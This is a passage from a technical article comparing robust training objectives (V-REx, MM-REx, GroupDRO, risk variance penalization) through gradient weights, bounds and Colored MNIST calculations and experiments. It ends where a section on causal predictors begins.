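$$\nabla J=\sum_e w_e\nabla R_e,\qquad w_e=\frac{1}{m}\big[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big]$$

The weights sum to one, again because the deviations sum to zero, so if all environments have the same gradient, V-REx takes the same step as ERM. An environment's weight is negative when its risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean.

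Predictor A from the first section had risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. Its weights under different objectives are:

| Objective | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (equal weights) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| V-REx, β = 1 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| V-REx, β = 2.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | −1.000 | −0.333 | 2.333 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 10 the threshold is only 0.05 below the mean, so environments 1 and 2 both have negative weights. Gradient descent on the whole objective then includes gradient ascent on their risks. Their risks can still fall if the changes that lower environment 3's risk also lower theirs.

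*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) derives the same weights and describes the ascent as a kind of "unlearning". The hypothesis is that memorizing examples lowers the risk only in the environment they come from, so that environment's risk drops below average and the ascent later removes what the model memorized. The paper's claim that every environment with below-average risk gets a negative weight is too strong. With β = 1, environments 1 and 2 have below-average risk but keep positive weights.

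GroupDRO weights are never negative, so raising an environment's risk never improves its objective. Its gradient is always a weighted average of the environment gradients and therefore lies in their convex hull. The V-REx gradient can lie outside that hull.

Unlike GroupDRO, V-REx also cannot keep the risks exactly equal when doing so requires unequal weights. When all the risks are equal, every weight is $1/m$ and the update is the same as for ERM, so the penalty has an effect only once the risks differ. In the steeper toy problem of the previous section, with $R_A=\theta^2$ and $R_B=4(1-\theta)^2$, the two risks are equal at θ = 2/3, and keeping the model there requires a weight of 2/3 on A. With two environments, V-REx gives A the weight $\tfrac12[1+\beta(R_A-R_B)]$, so A's risk has to stay above B's by about $1/(3\beta)$, which is about 0.03 at β = 10. GroupDRO leaves no gap because its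 weights can take any value between 0 and 1 when the risks are equal.

The same effect appears at the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands both objectives in powers of how strongly a model uses a feature. If a model that ignores the feature has the same risk in every environment, the V-REx penalty leaves the second-order term unchanged and first appears at fourth order. The penalty therefore has little influence on whether the model starts to use the feature, but a growing influence once the model relies on it. If the initial risks differ, the penalty has a second-order effect that favours features that predict the label better in the high-risk environments.

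Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, ran an experiment that fits this account. They trained a network on Colored MNIST with the colour removed, so that it used only shape, and then continued training on the coloured images with V-REx and five other methods. Even with the largest penalty in their search range, the networks drifted towards using colour, and accuracy on the test environment fell. The researchers suggest that the constraints have other solutions that use colour, or that the penalties are too weak to enforce the constraints. A penalty that is flat when the risks are equal would be one cause of this weakness.

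### From GroupDRO to MM-REx

MM-REx arrives at negative weights from the worst case instead. With $\lambda_{\min}$ as the lower limit on the weights, its objective is

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}$$

To find the maximum, first give every environment the minimum weight $\lambda_{\min}$. This leaves $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute, and the sum is largest when all of it goes to the environment with the largest risk. The objective is therefore

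$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e$$

Setting $k=1-m\lambda_{\min}$ and replacing the sum with $m\bar R$ gives a simpler form:

$$\bar R+k\,\big(\max_eR_e-\bar R\big)$$

Three of the objectives are thus members of one family:

| k | λ_min | Objective | Value for predictor A | Weights for predictor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/m | ERM (equal weights) | 0.30 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
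| 1 | 0 | GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1/m | MM-REx | 0.90 | −1/3, −1/3, 5/3 |
| 4 | −3/m | MM-REx | 1.50 | −1, −1, 3 |

Values of $k$ between 0 and 1 give a compromise between ERM and GroupDRO in which every environment keeps a weight of at least $(1-k)/m$. CVaR over environments instead puts an upper limit on the weights. For four environments with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, CVaR at α = 0.5 and this family at $k=2/3$ both equal 0.35. The weights are 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for CVaR, and 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 3/4 for the $k$-family.

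When $k \le 1$, lowering one environment's risk while the others stay the same never increases the objective. When $k > 1$, doing so increases the objective unless that environment has the highest risk. As $k$ goes to infinity, the objective grows without limit unless all the risks are equal, and Krueger and colleagues prove the corresponding result for V-REx as β goes to infinity. They recommend V-REx because they found it simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx. They suggest that its smoother gradients may explain the stability, since MM-REx weights jump whenever a different environment becomes the worst.

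The two methods also weight environments differently within a single step. MM-REx gives the same weight to every environment except the worst. In V-REx, the weight rises steadily with the risk, so an environment slightly better than average can have a positive weight while a much better one has a negative weight.

### Inside and outside the range of the training data

A data distribution can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for the probability of each possible example. Three training environments are then three points, and their mixtures fill the triangle between them. GroupDRO minimizes the highest risk over all distributions in the triangle.

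MM-REx guards against a larger triangle with the same centre. Its corners have the weights found above, $(1-k)/m$ on every environment plus an extra $k$ on one of them. That corner is the point

$$\bar P+k\,(P_e-\bar P)$$

where $\bar P$ is the equal mixture of the training environments. So $k$ is simply a magnification factor. At $k=2$, the method prepares for environments that differ from the average in the same ways as the training environments, but by twice as much.

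Colored MNIST is an example of how far beyond the training environments one can need to extrapolate. Colour and label agree 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so each lies 5 points from the midpoint of 85%. In the test environment they agree 10% of the time, which is 75 points from the midpoint. Reaching it requires $k=15$, or $\lambda_{\min}=-7$.

The enlarged range is symmetric, though. At $k=15$ it runs from 10% to 160% agreement between colour and label. At the upper end, they would disagree with a probability of −60%, which is impossible in any dataset. A rule that follows colour has a "risk" of −0.6 there, so its worst case is still the real environment at 10%. A rule that predicts the opposite of what colour suggests has a risk of 1.6 at the upper end, and MM-REx would penalize it for that.

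Extrapolation can produce negative probabilities long before it goes far enough to be useful. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two binary features and four training environments. The first feature equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, in all four combinations. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1/2$, and so $k=3$, the first feature's range grows to between 0.2 and 0.8, which is a sensible set of shifts to prepare for, but the second's grows to between −0.7 and 1.7. Because $k$ magnifies all the differences by the same factor, widening the first range this far makes the second include impossible probabilities.

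Extrapolation can also make optimization harder. A weighted sum of convex risks is convex if the weights are nonnegative, but may not be if some are negative. For example, if $R_1$ curves upwards three times as sharply as $R_2$, then $2R_2-R_1$ curves downwards. The convergence guarantee for GroupDRO therefore does not automatically extend to MM-REx, even for linear models.

### With two environments, the maximum is a standard deviation

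Let two environments have risks $R_1\le R_2$ and write $d=R_2-R_1$. The mean lies halfway between them, so the maximum is $d/2$ above it. Both deviations have size $d/2$, so the variance is $d^2/4$ and the standard deviation (SD) is also $d/2$. Therefore

$$\max(R_1,R_2)=\bar R+\mathrm{SD}$$

With two environments, the GroupDRO objective equals the mean risk plus one standard deviation of the risks, and the MM-REx objective equals the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. Both worst-case objectives therefore penalize differences in risk, and they differ from V-REx only in that V-REx squares the standard deviation.

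Squaring makes the strength of the penalty depend on the current gap. The V-REx weights for two environments are $\tfrac12(1\pm\beta d)$, while those of the $k$-family are $\tfrac12(1\pm k)$. So V-REx acts at each step like a member of the $k$-family with

$$k=\beta d=2\beta\cdot\mathrm{SD}$$

Suppose a model has error rates of 10% and 20%, as the colour rule does in Colored MNIST. Then $d$ is 0.1, and V-REx with β = 10 gives the same weights as GroupDRO. Once training has reduced $d$ to 0.01, the same β gives $k=0.1$, which is close to ERM, and matching GroupDRO would require β = 100. This may help explain why useful penalty weights are often so large. In one of their Colored MNIST experiments, Krueger and colleagues searched values from 100 to 1,000,000.

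### With more environments, only bounds remain

The identity fails for three or more environments because the same standard deviation is compatible with different maxima. Write $d_e=R_e-\bar R$ for the deviations and $M$ for the largest of them, so that $M=\max_eR_e-\bar R$. For $m$ environments,

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{m-1}}\;\le\;\max_eR_e-\bar R\;\le\;\sqrt{m-1}\cdot\mathrm{SD}$$

For the upper bound, the other $m-1$ deviations add up to $-M$, so their squares add up to at least $M^2/(m-1)$, with equality when they are all equal. The squares of all the deviations add up to $m\,\mathrm{SD}^2$, so $m\,\mathrm{SD}^2\ge M^2+M^2/(m-1)$, which rearranges to the upper bound.

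For the lower bound, let $L$ be the distance from the mean down to the smallest risk. Every deviation lies between $-L$ and $M$, so $(M-d_e)(d_e+L)\ge0$. Averaging this over the environments gives $\mathrm{SD}^2\le ML$. The deviations sum to zero, so $L$ equals the sum of the other $m-1$ deviations. None of these exceeds $M$, so $L\le(m-1)M$. Substituting this into $\mathrm{SD}^2\le ML$ gives the lower bound.

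With two environments both bounds equal the standard deviation, which recovers the identity. With five they are half the standard deviation and twice the standard deviation, and with ten they are a third and three times. The following sets of five risks have the same mean and, up to rounding, the same standard deviation:

| Pattern | Risks | Mean | SD | Maximum | (Maximum − mean) / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
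| One bad environment | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| Evenly spread | 0.22, 0.36, 0.50, 0.64, 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| One good environment | 0.10, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The V-REx objective has the same value for all three, for any β. The GroupDRO objective is much lower for the last, as is the MM-REx objective for any $k$. The variance penalizes an unusually easy environment as much as an unusually hard one.

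With β = 5, V-REx's gradient weights in the first pattern are 0 for each of the four ordinary environments and 1 for the bad one, so V-REx and GroupDRO make the same update. In the last pattern, the weights are 0.4 for each of the four ordinary environments and −0.6 for the good one. The negative weight pushes the good environment's risk up, whereas GroupDRO gives that environment zero weight and divides its weight among the other four.

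### Penalizing the standard deviation

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replace the variance in V-REx with its square root. Their method, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), minimizes

$$\bar R+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{SD}$$

and its gradient weights are

$$w_e=\frac{1}{m}\Big[1+\lambda\,\frac{R_e-\bar R}{\mathrm{SD}}\Big]$$

With a standard deviation penalty, the weights depend on how far each environment's risk lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the risks. If all the gaps shrink by a factor of ten, these weights stay the same, whereas the V-REx penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the average risk. Rescaling the loss also does not change the right λ, while doubling every loss means that β must be halved. However, the standard deviation penalty has a kink where all the risks are equal, because the standard deviation has no gradient at zero.

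Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing λ. They treat the training environments as a random sample from a larger population and seek an upper confidence limit on the average risk in that population. By the central limit theorem, this confidence limit for a fixed predictor is approximately the RVP objective with λ equal to a normal quantile divided by $\sqrt m$. For three environments and the 97.5% quantile, λ is 1.96/√3, or about 1.13.

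The approximation is poor for so few environments. If the risks are normally distributed, the exact limit uses a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, and λ becomes 3.04. The limit also doesn't apply to a predictor that was chosen in training for its low objective. The rule is best seen as a reasonable starting point for tuning, and it concerns the average risk over future environments rather than the worst.

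Xie and colleagues' more important claim is that RVP is equivalent to MM-REx. They argue that, for a given predictor and a given limit on the negative weights, there is a coefficient λ at which the two objectives have the same value. They conclude that tuning one is equivalent to tuning the other.

The first statement is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The matching coefficient is

$$\lambda=k\cdot\frac{\max_eR_e-\bar R}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

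which depends on the predictor when $m$ is greater than 2. For $k=1$ it is 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 in the three patterns above. Training compares many predictors under one fixed λ, and no fixed λ reproduces the ranking by MM-REx here, because RVP gives all three patterns the same value. Disagreements in the other direction are possible too. Risks of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same mean and maximum as risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so MM-REx is indifferent between them, but RVP prefers the second set.

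Two further theorems by Xie and colleagues, under the heading of uniform equivalence, show that, with high probability, mean plus λ standard deviations equals the worst case over weights that satisfy the MM-REx limit *and* stay within a certain distance of equal weights. Because MM-REx has no such distance limit, the theorems give only a lower bound on it, and the two objectives can still rank predictors differently.

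Without a limit on negative weights, RVP is the worst case over weight vectors inside a ball centred on equal weights, with radius set by λ. MM-REx is the worst case over an enlarged triangle, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. With three environments, the RVP circle just fits inside the GroupDRO triangle at λ = 0.71 and just encloses it at λ = 1.41, but no circle can match a triangle of any size. With two environments, both sets are line segments, and RVP and MM-REx are exactly equivalent. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence, which is why they added Colored MNIST experiments with five training environments.

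RVP is an ordinary robust objective when λ is at most $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, because the ball then contains no negative weights and every weight vector in it is a real mixture of environments. For three environments, this limit is 0.71. The suggested λ of 1.13 is above it and gives predictor A weights of −0.02, 0.16 and 0.86.

### Variance across examples

Older work connects robustness and variance in much the same way, but for single examples. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) start by asking how far a model's risk on new data from the *same* distribution might exceed its average loss on $n$ training examples. The excess tends to be larger when the losses vary more, so it makes sense to minimize the average loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation.

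They connect this penalty to a worst case over a chi-squared ball, the set of all reweightings of the examples that stay within a certain chi-squared distance of equal weights. Let the examples have losses $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$. The adversary chooses nonnegative weights $p_i$ that sum to one and satisfy

$$\tfrac12\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le\rho$$

Because the changes in weight sum to zero, the gain over the average loss is the sum of each change times $z_i-\bar z$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that, for a fixed budget, this sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the deviations:

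$$p_i=\frac1n\Big[1+\lambda\,\frac{z_i-\bar z}{s}\Big],\qquad\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}$$

The worst-case loss is then $\bar z+\lambda s$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains that the adversary gives more weight to examples with above-average losses and less to the rest. These weights have the same form as those of RVP, but they apply to examples instead of environments.

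The formula is exact only if none of these weights is negative, meaning no loss is more than $s/\lambda$ below the mean. Otherwise the true worst case is lower than $\bar z+\lambda s$, by at most $\lambda^2$ times the range of the losses. With 10,000 examples and ρ = 2, λ is 0.02, so a loss would have to be more than 50 standard deviations below the mean to break the condition, and the error is at most 0.04% of the range. With three environments and the same ρ, λ is 1.15, so a loss more than 0.87 standard deviations below the mean breaks the condition, and the error bound is larger than the range. The approximation is therefore accurate for thousands of examples, but it does not justify treating GroupDRO and variance penalties as interchangeable for a handful of environments.

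Kuhn and colleagues give a general version, in which the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is an upper bound on the worst case for a chi-squared ball of any size. For bounded losses, this bound matches the worst case to leading order as the ball shrinks, and the same holds for most other smooth divergences.

Where the two differ, the robust form has a practical advantage. It is a maximum over averages with nonnegative weights, so it is convex whenever the loss is. The standard deviation of a convex loss may not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the loss $|\theta-X|$ with $X$ equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Its standard deviation rises from 0.75 at θ = 0 to 1.02 at θ = 1 and 1.41 at θ = 2, and stays there for all larger θ. It is therefore not convex, because a convex function that has started to rise cannot level off. The penalty also has several local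 minima, where gradient descent can get stuck.

The variance across examples and the variance across environments can favour opposite predictors. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the colour and shape rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Mean error | SD across environments | SD across examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0.43 |

The shape rule's risk does not vary across environments, so a strong enough penalty on that variance selects it. Penalizing variance across examples would never favour shape, however strong the penalty, because the colour rule has both the lower mean and the lower standard deviation across examples. A rule with error rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$ across examples. This variance rises with $p$ until $p = 1/2$, so for error rates below 50%, penalizing it only strengthens the preference for the rule with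 the fewest mistakes.

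## When the two objectives choose the same predictor

GroupDRO has one solution, or several tied ones, while V-REx has a different solution for each β. The clearest one to compare with GroupDRO's is the solution V-REx approaches as β grows. This is the *best equal-risk predictor*, which has the lowest risk among all predictors whose risk is exactly the same in every training environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses this as its formal definition of satisfying the risk extrapolation principle.

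To see why V-REx approaches the best equal-risk predictor as β grows, let $c$ be that predictor's common risk. Its risks have zero variance, so its V-REx objective equals $c$ for every β. The predictor that minimizes the objective does at least as well, so its mean risk plus β times its variance is at most $c$. Its mean risk is therefore at most $c$, and if losses are never negative, its variance is at most $c/\beta$, which shrinks to zero as β grows. If the risks are continuous and the set of parameters is closed and bounded, any limit of these minimizers has equal risks, with a common value of at most $c$. That value must equal $c$, because $c$ is the lowest risk an equal-risk predictor can have.

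### The condition

Two statements settle when this limit agrees with GroupDRO:

1. If a GroupDRO solution has the same risk in every environment, it is also a best equal-risk predictor.
2. A best equal-risk predictor solves GroupDRO exactly when no predictor has all its training risks below $c$.

Neither proof needs convexity, and both use the fact that an equal-risk predictor's largest risk is its common risk. In the first, another equal-risk predictor with a lower common risk would also have a lower largest risk, so the original predictor would not solve GroupDRO. In the second, a best equal-risk predictor has a largest risk of $c$, so it fails to solve GroupDRO only if some predictor's risks are all below $c$.

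In the first section's example, GroupDRO selected B because all of B's risks were below C's common risk of 0.50. The two methods can also differ when predictors tie on worst-group risk. GroupDRO gives risks of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) the same score, whereas V-REx selects the first for large enough β.

With two environments and convex risks, the GroupDRO solution has equal risks whenever each environment has a single best predictor that does worse in the other environment than in its own. To see why, suppose environment 1 had the strictly higher risk at the solution. It would still have the higher risk after any small enough change to the predictor, so the solution would have to be a local minimum of $R_1$. Because $R_1$ is convex, the solution would then be environment 1's best predictor, which by assumption has a higher risk in environment 2, a contradiction. The same argument rules out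 a strictly higher risk in environment 2.

The test fails when one environment is easier than the other, so that the best predictor for the hard environment has lower risk in the easy one. GroupDRO then gives the same result as training on the hard environment alone.

A small problem from Krueger and colleagues shows both cases. A model must label inputs as costly or cheap but cannot tell them apart, so it can only choose the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". Suppose calling a costly input cheap has a loss of 4 and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. In an environment where a share $q$ of the inputs is costly, the risk is $(1-p)(1-q)+4pq$.

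| Costly share in the two environments | GroupDRO solution | Its risks | Best equal-risk predictor | Its risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | p = 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | p = 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 30% and 50% | p = 0 | 0.7, 0.5 | p = 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

At $p=0.2$ the risk is 0.8 for every value of $q$. This is the lowest worst-case risk over all possible environments, and GroupDRO finds $p=0.2$ only if the training environments lie on either side of $q=0.2$. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage of risk extrapolation. In the second row, though, always answering "costly" is better than $p=0.2$ in both training environments and in any new environment where more than 20% of the inputs are costly.

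### Colored MNIST by hand

Colored MNIST has the same structure as the second row. The colour rule has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 in training and 0.90 at test, while the shape rule has an error rate of 0.25 in every environment. Both of colour's training risks are below 0.25, so the condition for agreement fails and GroupDRO selects colour.

In the *k*-family of the previous section, the objective is the mean risk plus $k$ times the distance from the mean to the maximum. This is $0.15+0.05k$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective only when $k$ is above 2, or $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. At $k=2$ the family extrapolates to an environment where colour and label agree 75% of the time, so colour and shape both err on 25% of images.

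With two environments, the standard deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues is the same objective with λ in place of $k$, so λ must also exceed 2. Their rule for choosing λ gives 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, so the model would still predict from colour.

For V-REx, colour's objective is $0.15+0.0025\beta$. It exceeds shape's 0.25 when β is above 40.

A model does not have to rely on only one cue. Suppose it follows shape on a random fraction $t$ of the inputs and colour on the rest, and write $s=1-t$ for the share that follows colour. Its mean training error is $0.25-0.10s$ and the standard deviation of its two errors is $0.05s$, so the V-REx objective is

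$$0.25-0.10s+0.0025\beta s^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s=20/\beta$. For β up to 20 the model uses only colour, and beyond that its reliance on colour falls gradually. Other rules based on the two cues do no better. The test error is $0.25+0.65s$, or $0.25+13/\beta$ once β exceeds 20:

| β | Share that follows colour | Error, 90% environment | Error, 80% environment | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
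| 20 or less | 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.380 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.315 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.247 | 0.249 | 0.263 |

At β = 40, where pure shape and pure colour tie, the best mixture of the two still does worse than guessing at test time. β must reach 1,300 before the best mixture's test error is within one percentage point of shape's.

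The MM-REx solution instead jumps from all colour to all shape as $k$ passes 2, because its objective for the mixture, $0.25+(0.05k-0.10)s$, is linear in $s$. For V-REx, the effective $k$ is β times the gap between the two risks. At its solution the gap is $0.10\times20/\beta$, so the effective $k$ is 2 for every β above 20. A larger β shrinks the gap until the penalty again just offsets the reduction in risk from using colour.

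### Why averages and worst cases cannot prefer shape

Shape has a higher error than colour in both training environments, so switching from shape to colour lowers every training risk. An objective is *monotone* if it never rises when every training risk falls. A monotone objective is therefore never lower for shape than for colour.

ERM is monotone under any nonnegative weights because a weighted average of the environments' risks falls when all the risks fall. GroupDRO and CVaR over environments at any level α are maxima of such averages. They are monotone too, because the largest average falls when all the averages fall.

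The *k*-family objective can be written as $(1-k)\bar R+k\max_eR_e$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, both coefficients are nonnegative and the objective is monotone. For any $k$ above 1 it is not. Start with two equal risks, and lower one by δ and the other by a smaller amount ε. The objective changes by

$$-\frac{\delta+\varepsilon}{2}+k\,\frac{\delta-\varepsilon}{2}$$

which is positive when $k$ exceeds $(\delta+\varepsilon)/(\delta-\varepsilon)$. This ratio can be as close to 1 as one likes if ε is small enough, so monotonicity fails as soon as $k$ passes 1. Moving from shape to colour lowers the errors by 0.15 and 0.05, which gives a ratio of 2, the threshold found above. With more environments, the same thing happens if the worst risk falls only slightly while the others fall a lot.

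When an environment's risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean, its gradient weight in V-REx is negative, so the objective is no longer monotone and lowering that risk further increases it. With two environments whose risks are error rates between 0 and 1, this cannot happen if β is at most 1. That is far below the β of 40 that V-REx needs to prefer shape to colour.

Because a variance penalty gives up monotonicity, it can discard a feature that helps in every training environment, whether or not that feature is reliable. Reliable and unreliable features can produce identical training risks. If the feature with errors of 0.10 and 0.20 were a cause of the label, and the second environment had noisier labels, the four numbers would be the same and V-REx would make the same choice.

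On Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label better than colour in environments where colour and label agree less than 75% of the time, and colour predicts it better above that. Suppose colour will either keep its average training error of 0.15 or reverse and have an error of 0.90. Then shape has the lower expected error if the probability of a reversal is above about 13%. The training risks alone do not determine that probability.

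### Cross-entropy instead of error rates

Networks train on cross-entropy rather than on error rates. For a model that sees only the two cues, exact calculation gives the following losses:

| Solution | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.38 | 10% |
| GroupDRO, or V-REx with β ≈ 9.3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 10% |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 75% |
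| Shape only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 75% |

Shape again has a higher loss in both training environments, so no monotone objective can favour it. GroupDRO fits the 80% environment alone, where its loss is 0.415, compared with 0.423 for ERM. Its predictions from colour are therefore a little less confident, but they still follow colour when the two cues conflict.

The second row shows another way the two objectives can agree. If the GroupDRO solution fits the harder environment alone and leaves a gap of $d$ between the two risks, V-REx with $\beta=1/d$ gives the harder environment a weight of 1 and the easier one a weight of 0. The GroupDRO solution is then also a stationary point of V-REx. Here $d$ is about 0.108, so $\beta$ is about 9.3. Even when the limits differ, then, V-REx can reach the worst-case solution at a moderate $\beta$ before approaching the equal-risk solution as $\beta$ grows.

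The accuracy now jumps from 10% to 75% at β ≈ 24 instead of improving gradually. At this point the effective $k$ passes 2 and the model starts to follow shape when the cues conflict. Above it, colour still affects the model's confidence but not its answers.

### Measured results

Krueger and colleagues trained networks on the actual coloured images. They compared their two methods with GroupDRO, which they call "risk interpolation", ERM, and invariant risk minimization (IRM). The table also includes a network trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour. The ERM, IRM and greyscale figures match those that Arjovsky and colleagues reported as averages over ten runs.

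| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94% |
| GroupDRO | 88.9% | 22.3% | 89% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% | 8% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% | 4% |
| Greyscale network | 73.5% | 73.0% | 1% |

The last column uses the mixture calculation to estimate the share of inputs on which the network follows colour. Following colour gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test, while following shape gives the same accuracy in both, however well the network has learned the shapes. The estimate is therefore the drop in accuracy divided by 75 points. It is rough because memorizing training examples also increases the drop. ERM and GroupDRO must have memorized some examples, since no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training.

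The results match the calculation closely. GroupDRO behaves almost like ERM. Its test accuracy is 5 points higher, which is about one standard deviation of its own result (4.6 points). Both risk extrapolation methods lose about 15 points of training accuracy and gain more than 40 points of test accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues state that some of the results in the table come from tuning on the test set, and their V-REx and MM-REx runs reused the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. It is safest to read the table as showing which solutions the objectives can reach, not what accuracy to expect when the test environment is unknown. Tuning on test data can only raise test accuracy, so it may have inflated the high accuracies but does not explain why GroupDRO's is so low.

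Another experiment varied the penalty and measured the networks' risks on environments with many levels of agreement. As β grew, the risks became more equal across environments. The worst-case *training* risk was lowest at β = 100 (50 in the convention used here), and Krueger and colleagues point out that GroupDRO would select that solution. Stronger penalties raised the worst training risk but gave better results when the colours reversed. In the exact calculation for two cues, the worst-case risk is lowest at a smaller penalty, about 9.3, but these networks had to learn the shapes from a limited number of images.

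The timing of the penalty also mattered a great deal. The best results came from training with a weak penalty for about 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and then increasing it sharply. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards giving the same answer for every image, which also makes the risks equal.

Settings that worked were even harder to find when the two training environments also differed in how often each class, digit or shade of colour appeared. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each case. In three of the harder cases, V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials, and IRM never did.

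Xie and colleagues tested the trained networks in nine environments, where colour and label agreed 10% to 90% of the time. When the two training environments had 80% and 90% agreement, networks trained with V-REx, IRM or the researchers' own standard deviation penalty learned to use the digits, but those trained with ERM or GroupDRO did not. The three invariance methods also succeeded with five training environments. These figures are again favourable because the researchers report the best test accuracy reached at any point during 500 epochs.

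They also tried to equalize the risks without minimizing them, using an objective that pulled the risk in each environment first towards 0.5 and then towards 5,000. The networks first learned to follow colour and later to predict the opposite of what colour indicated, and they ignored the digits throughout. The first target may have encouraged this, because if the loss was cross-entropy, shape alone cannot bring it below 0.56. Still, the experiment is a warning that pushing risks towards a common value does not by itself lead to the invariant feature.

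### Choosing β without test data

The monotonicity argument applies to choosing settings as well as to training. A practitioner without test data might select β by average accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. This criterion is monotone, so it favours models that use colour and tends to undo the penalty's effect.

This may be why V-REx showed no advantage on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a suite for comparing methods under common rules. Krueger and colleagues chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, and V-REx reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. These accuracies are not comparable with those in the table above because DomainBed averages over several choices of test environment.

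### The worst case for colour, and better environments

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) ask how badly a trained classifier could do when only the assignment of colours to labels can change. Their method learns from the training data to generate images for a given label and colour, then searches for the assignment that gives the classifier its highest error.

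| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 0.95 |
| GroupDRO | about 0.90 |
| IRM | about 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Greyscale network | 0.25 |

In the worst assignment, colour and label always disagree, whereas in the usual test environment they disagree 90% of the time. Using the mixture calculation to extend the earlier measurements to this case gives errors of about 0.92 for ERM and 0.87 for GroupDRO, close to the values here. GroupDRO therefore keeps its small advantage under a different kind of evaluation. IRM does much worse than its earlier results suggest, possibly because the settings differed. Jalaldoust and colleagues did not test V-REx.

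GroupDRO can find the shape rule if the training environments differ enough. If the 80% environment is replaced with one where colour and label agree 70% of the time, colour errs on 30% of the images there and shape on 25%, so GroupDRO selects shape. Shape's risks are also equal across environments, so the two objectives agree. V-REx approaches the shape rule with a much weaker penalty than before, because the share of inputs that follow colour falls to $2.5/\beta$ instead of $20/\beta$. ERM with equal weights still selects colour, whose average error is 20%. A real environment with less than 75% agreement therefore has the same effect on GroupDRO as negative weights have on MM-REx.

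Jalaldoust and colleagues generate such environments automatically. Their algorithm, causal robust optimization, alternates between finding the worst colour assignment for the current classifier and running GroupDRO on all the environments generated so far. On Colored MNIST, it started from a random classifier and generated images in which almost all the green ones had the same label. The next classifier learned to use colour, so the algorithm generated images with the opposite association. Colour didn't predict the label consistently across the two sets, so GroupDRO learned the digits, with a worst-case error of about 0.25.

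This comparison is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because their algorithm receives a causal diagram that the other methods do not. In the diagram, the colouring may change but the relation between digit and label stays the same. V-REx has to infer something similar from a 10-point difference between two error rates.

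## Worst cases over many environments and the causal predictor

GroupDRO learned the shape rule on Colored MNIST once the training environments included one where colour predicted the label less accurately than shape. Causal models help explain when this happens in general, because they specify which changes between environments are possible.

A *causal mechanism* is the rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these rules and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, holding a lighter to a thermometer changes its reading but not the room's temperature. Predictions of the room's temperature from the thermometer will then be wrong, but predictions from the heating setting will be as good as before.

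If environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, the mechanism that produces the label is the same in all of them. The *causal predictor* uses this mechanism to predict the label from its direct causes alone.

### A cause, a label and an effect

Suppose a label $Y$ has one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$:

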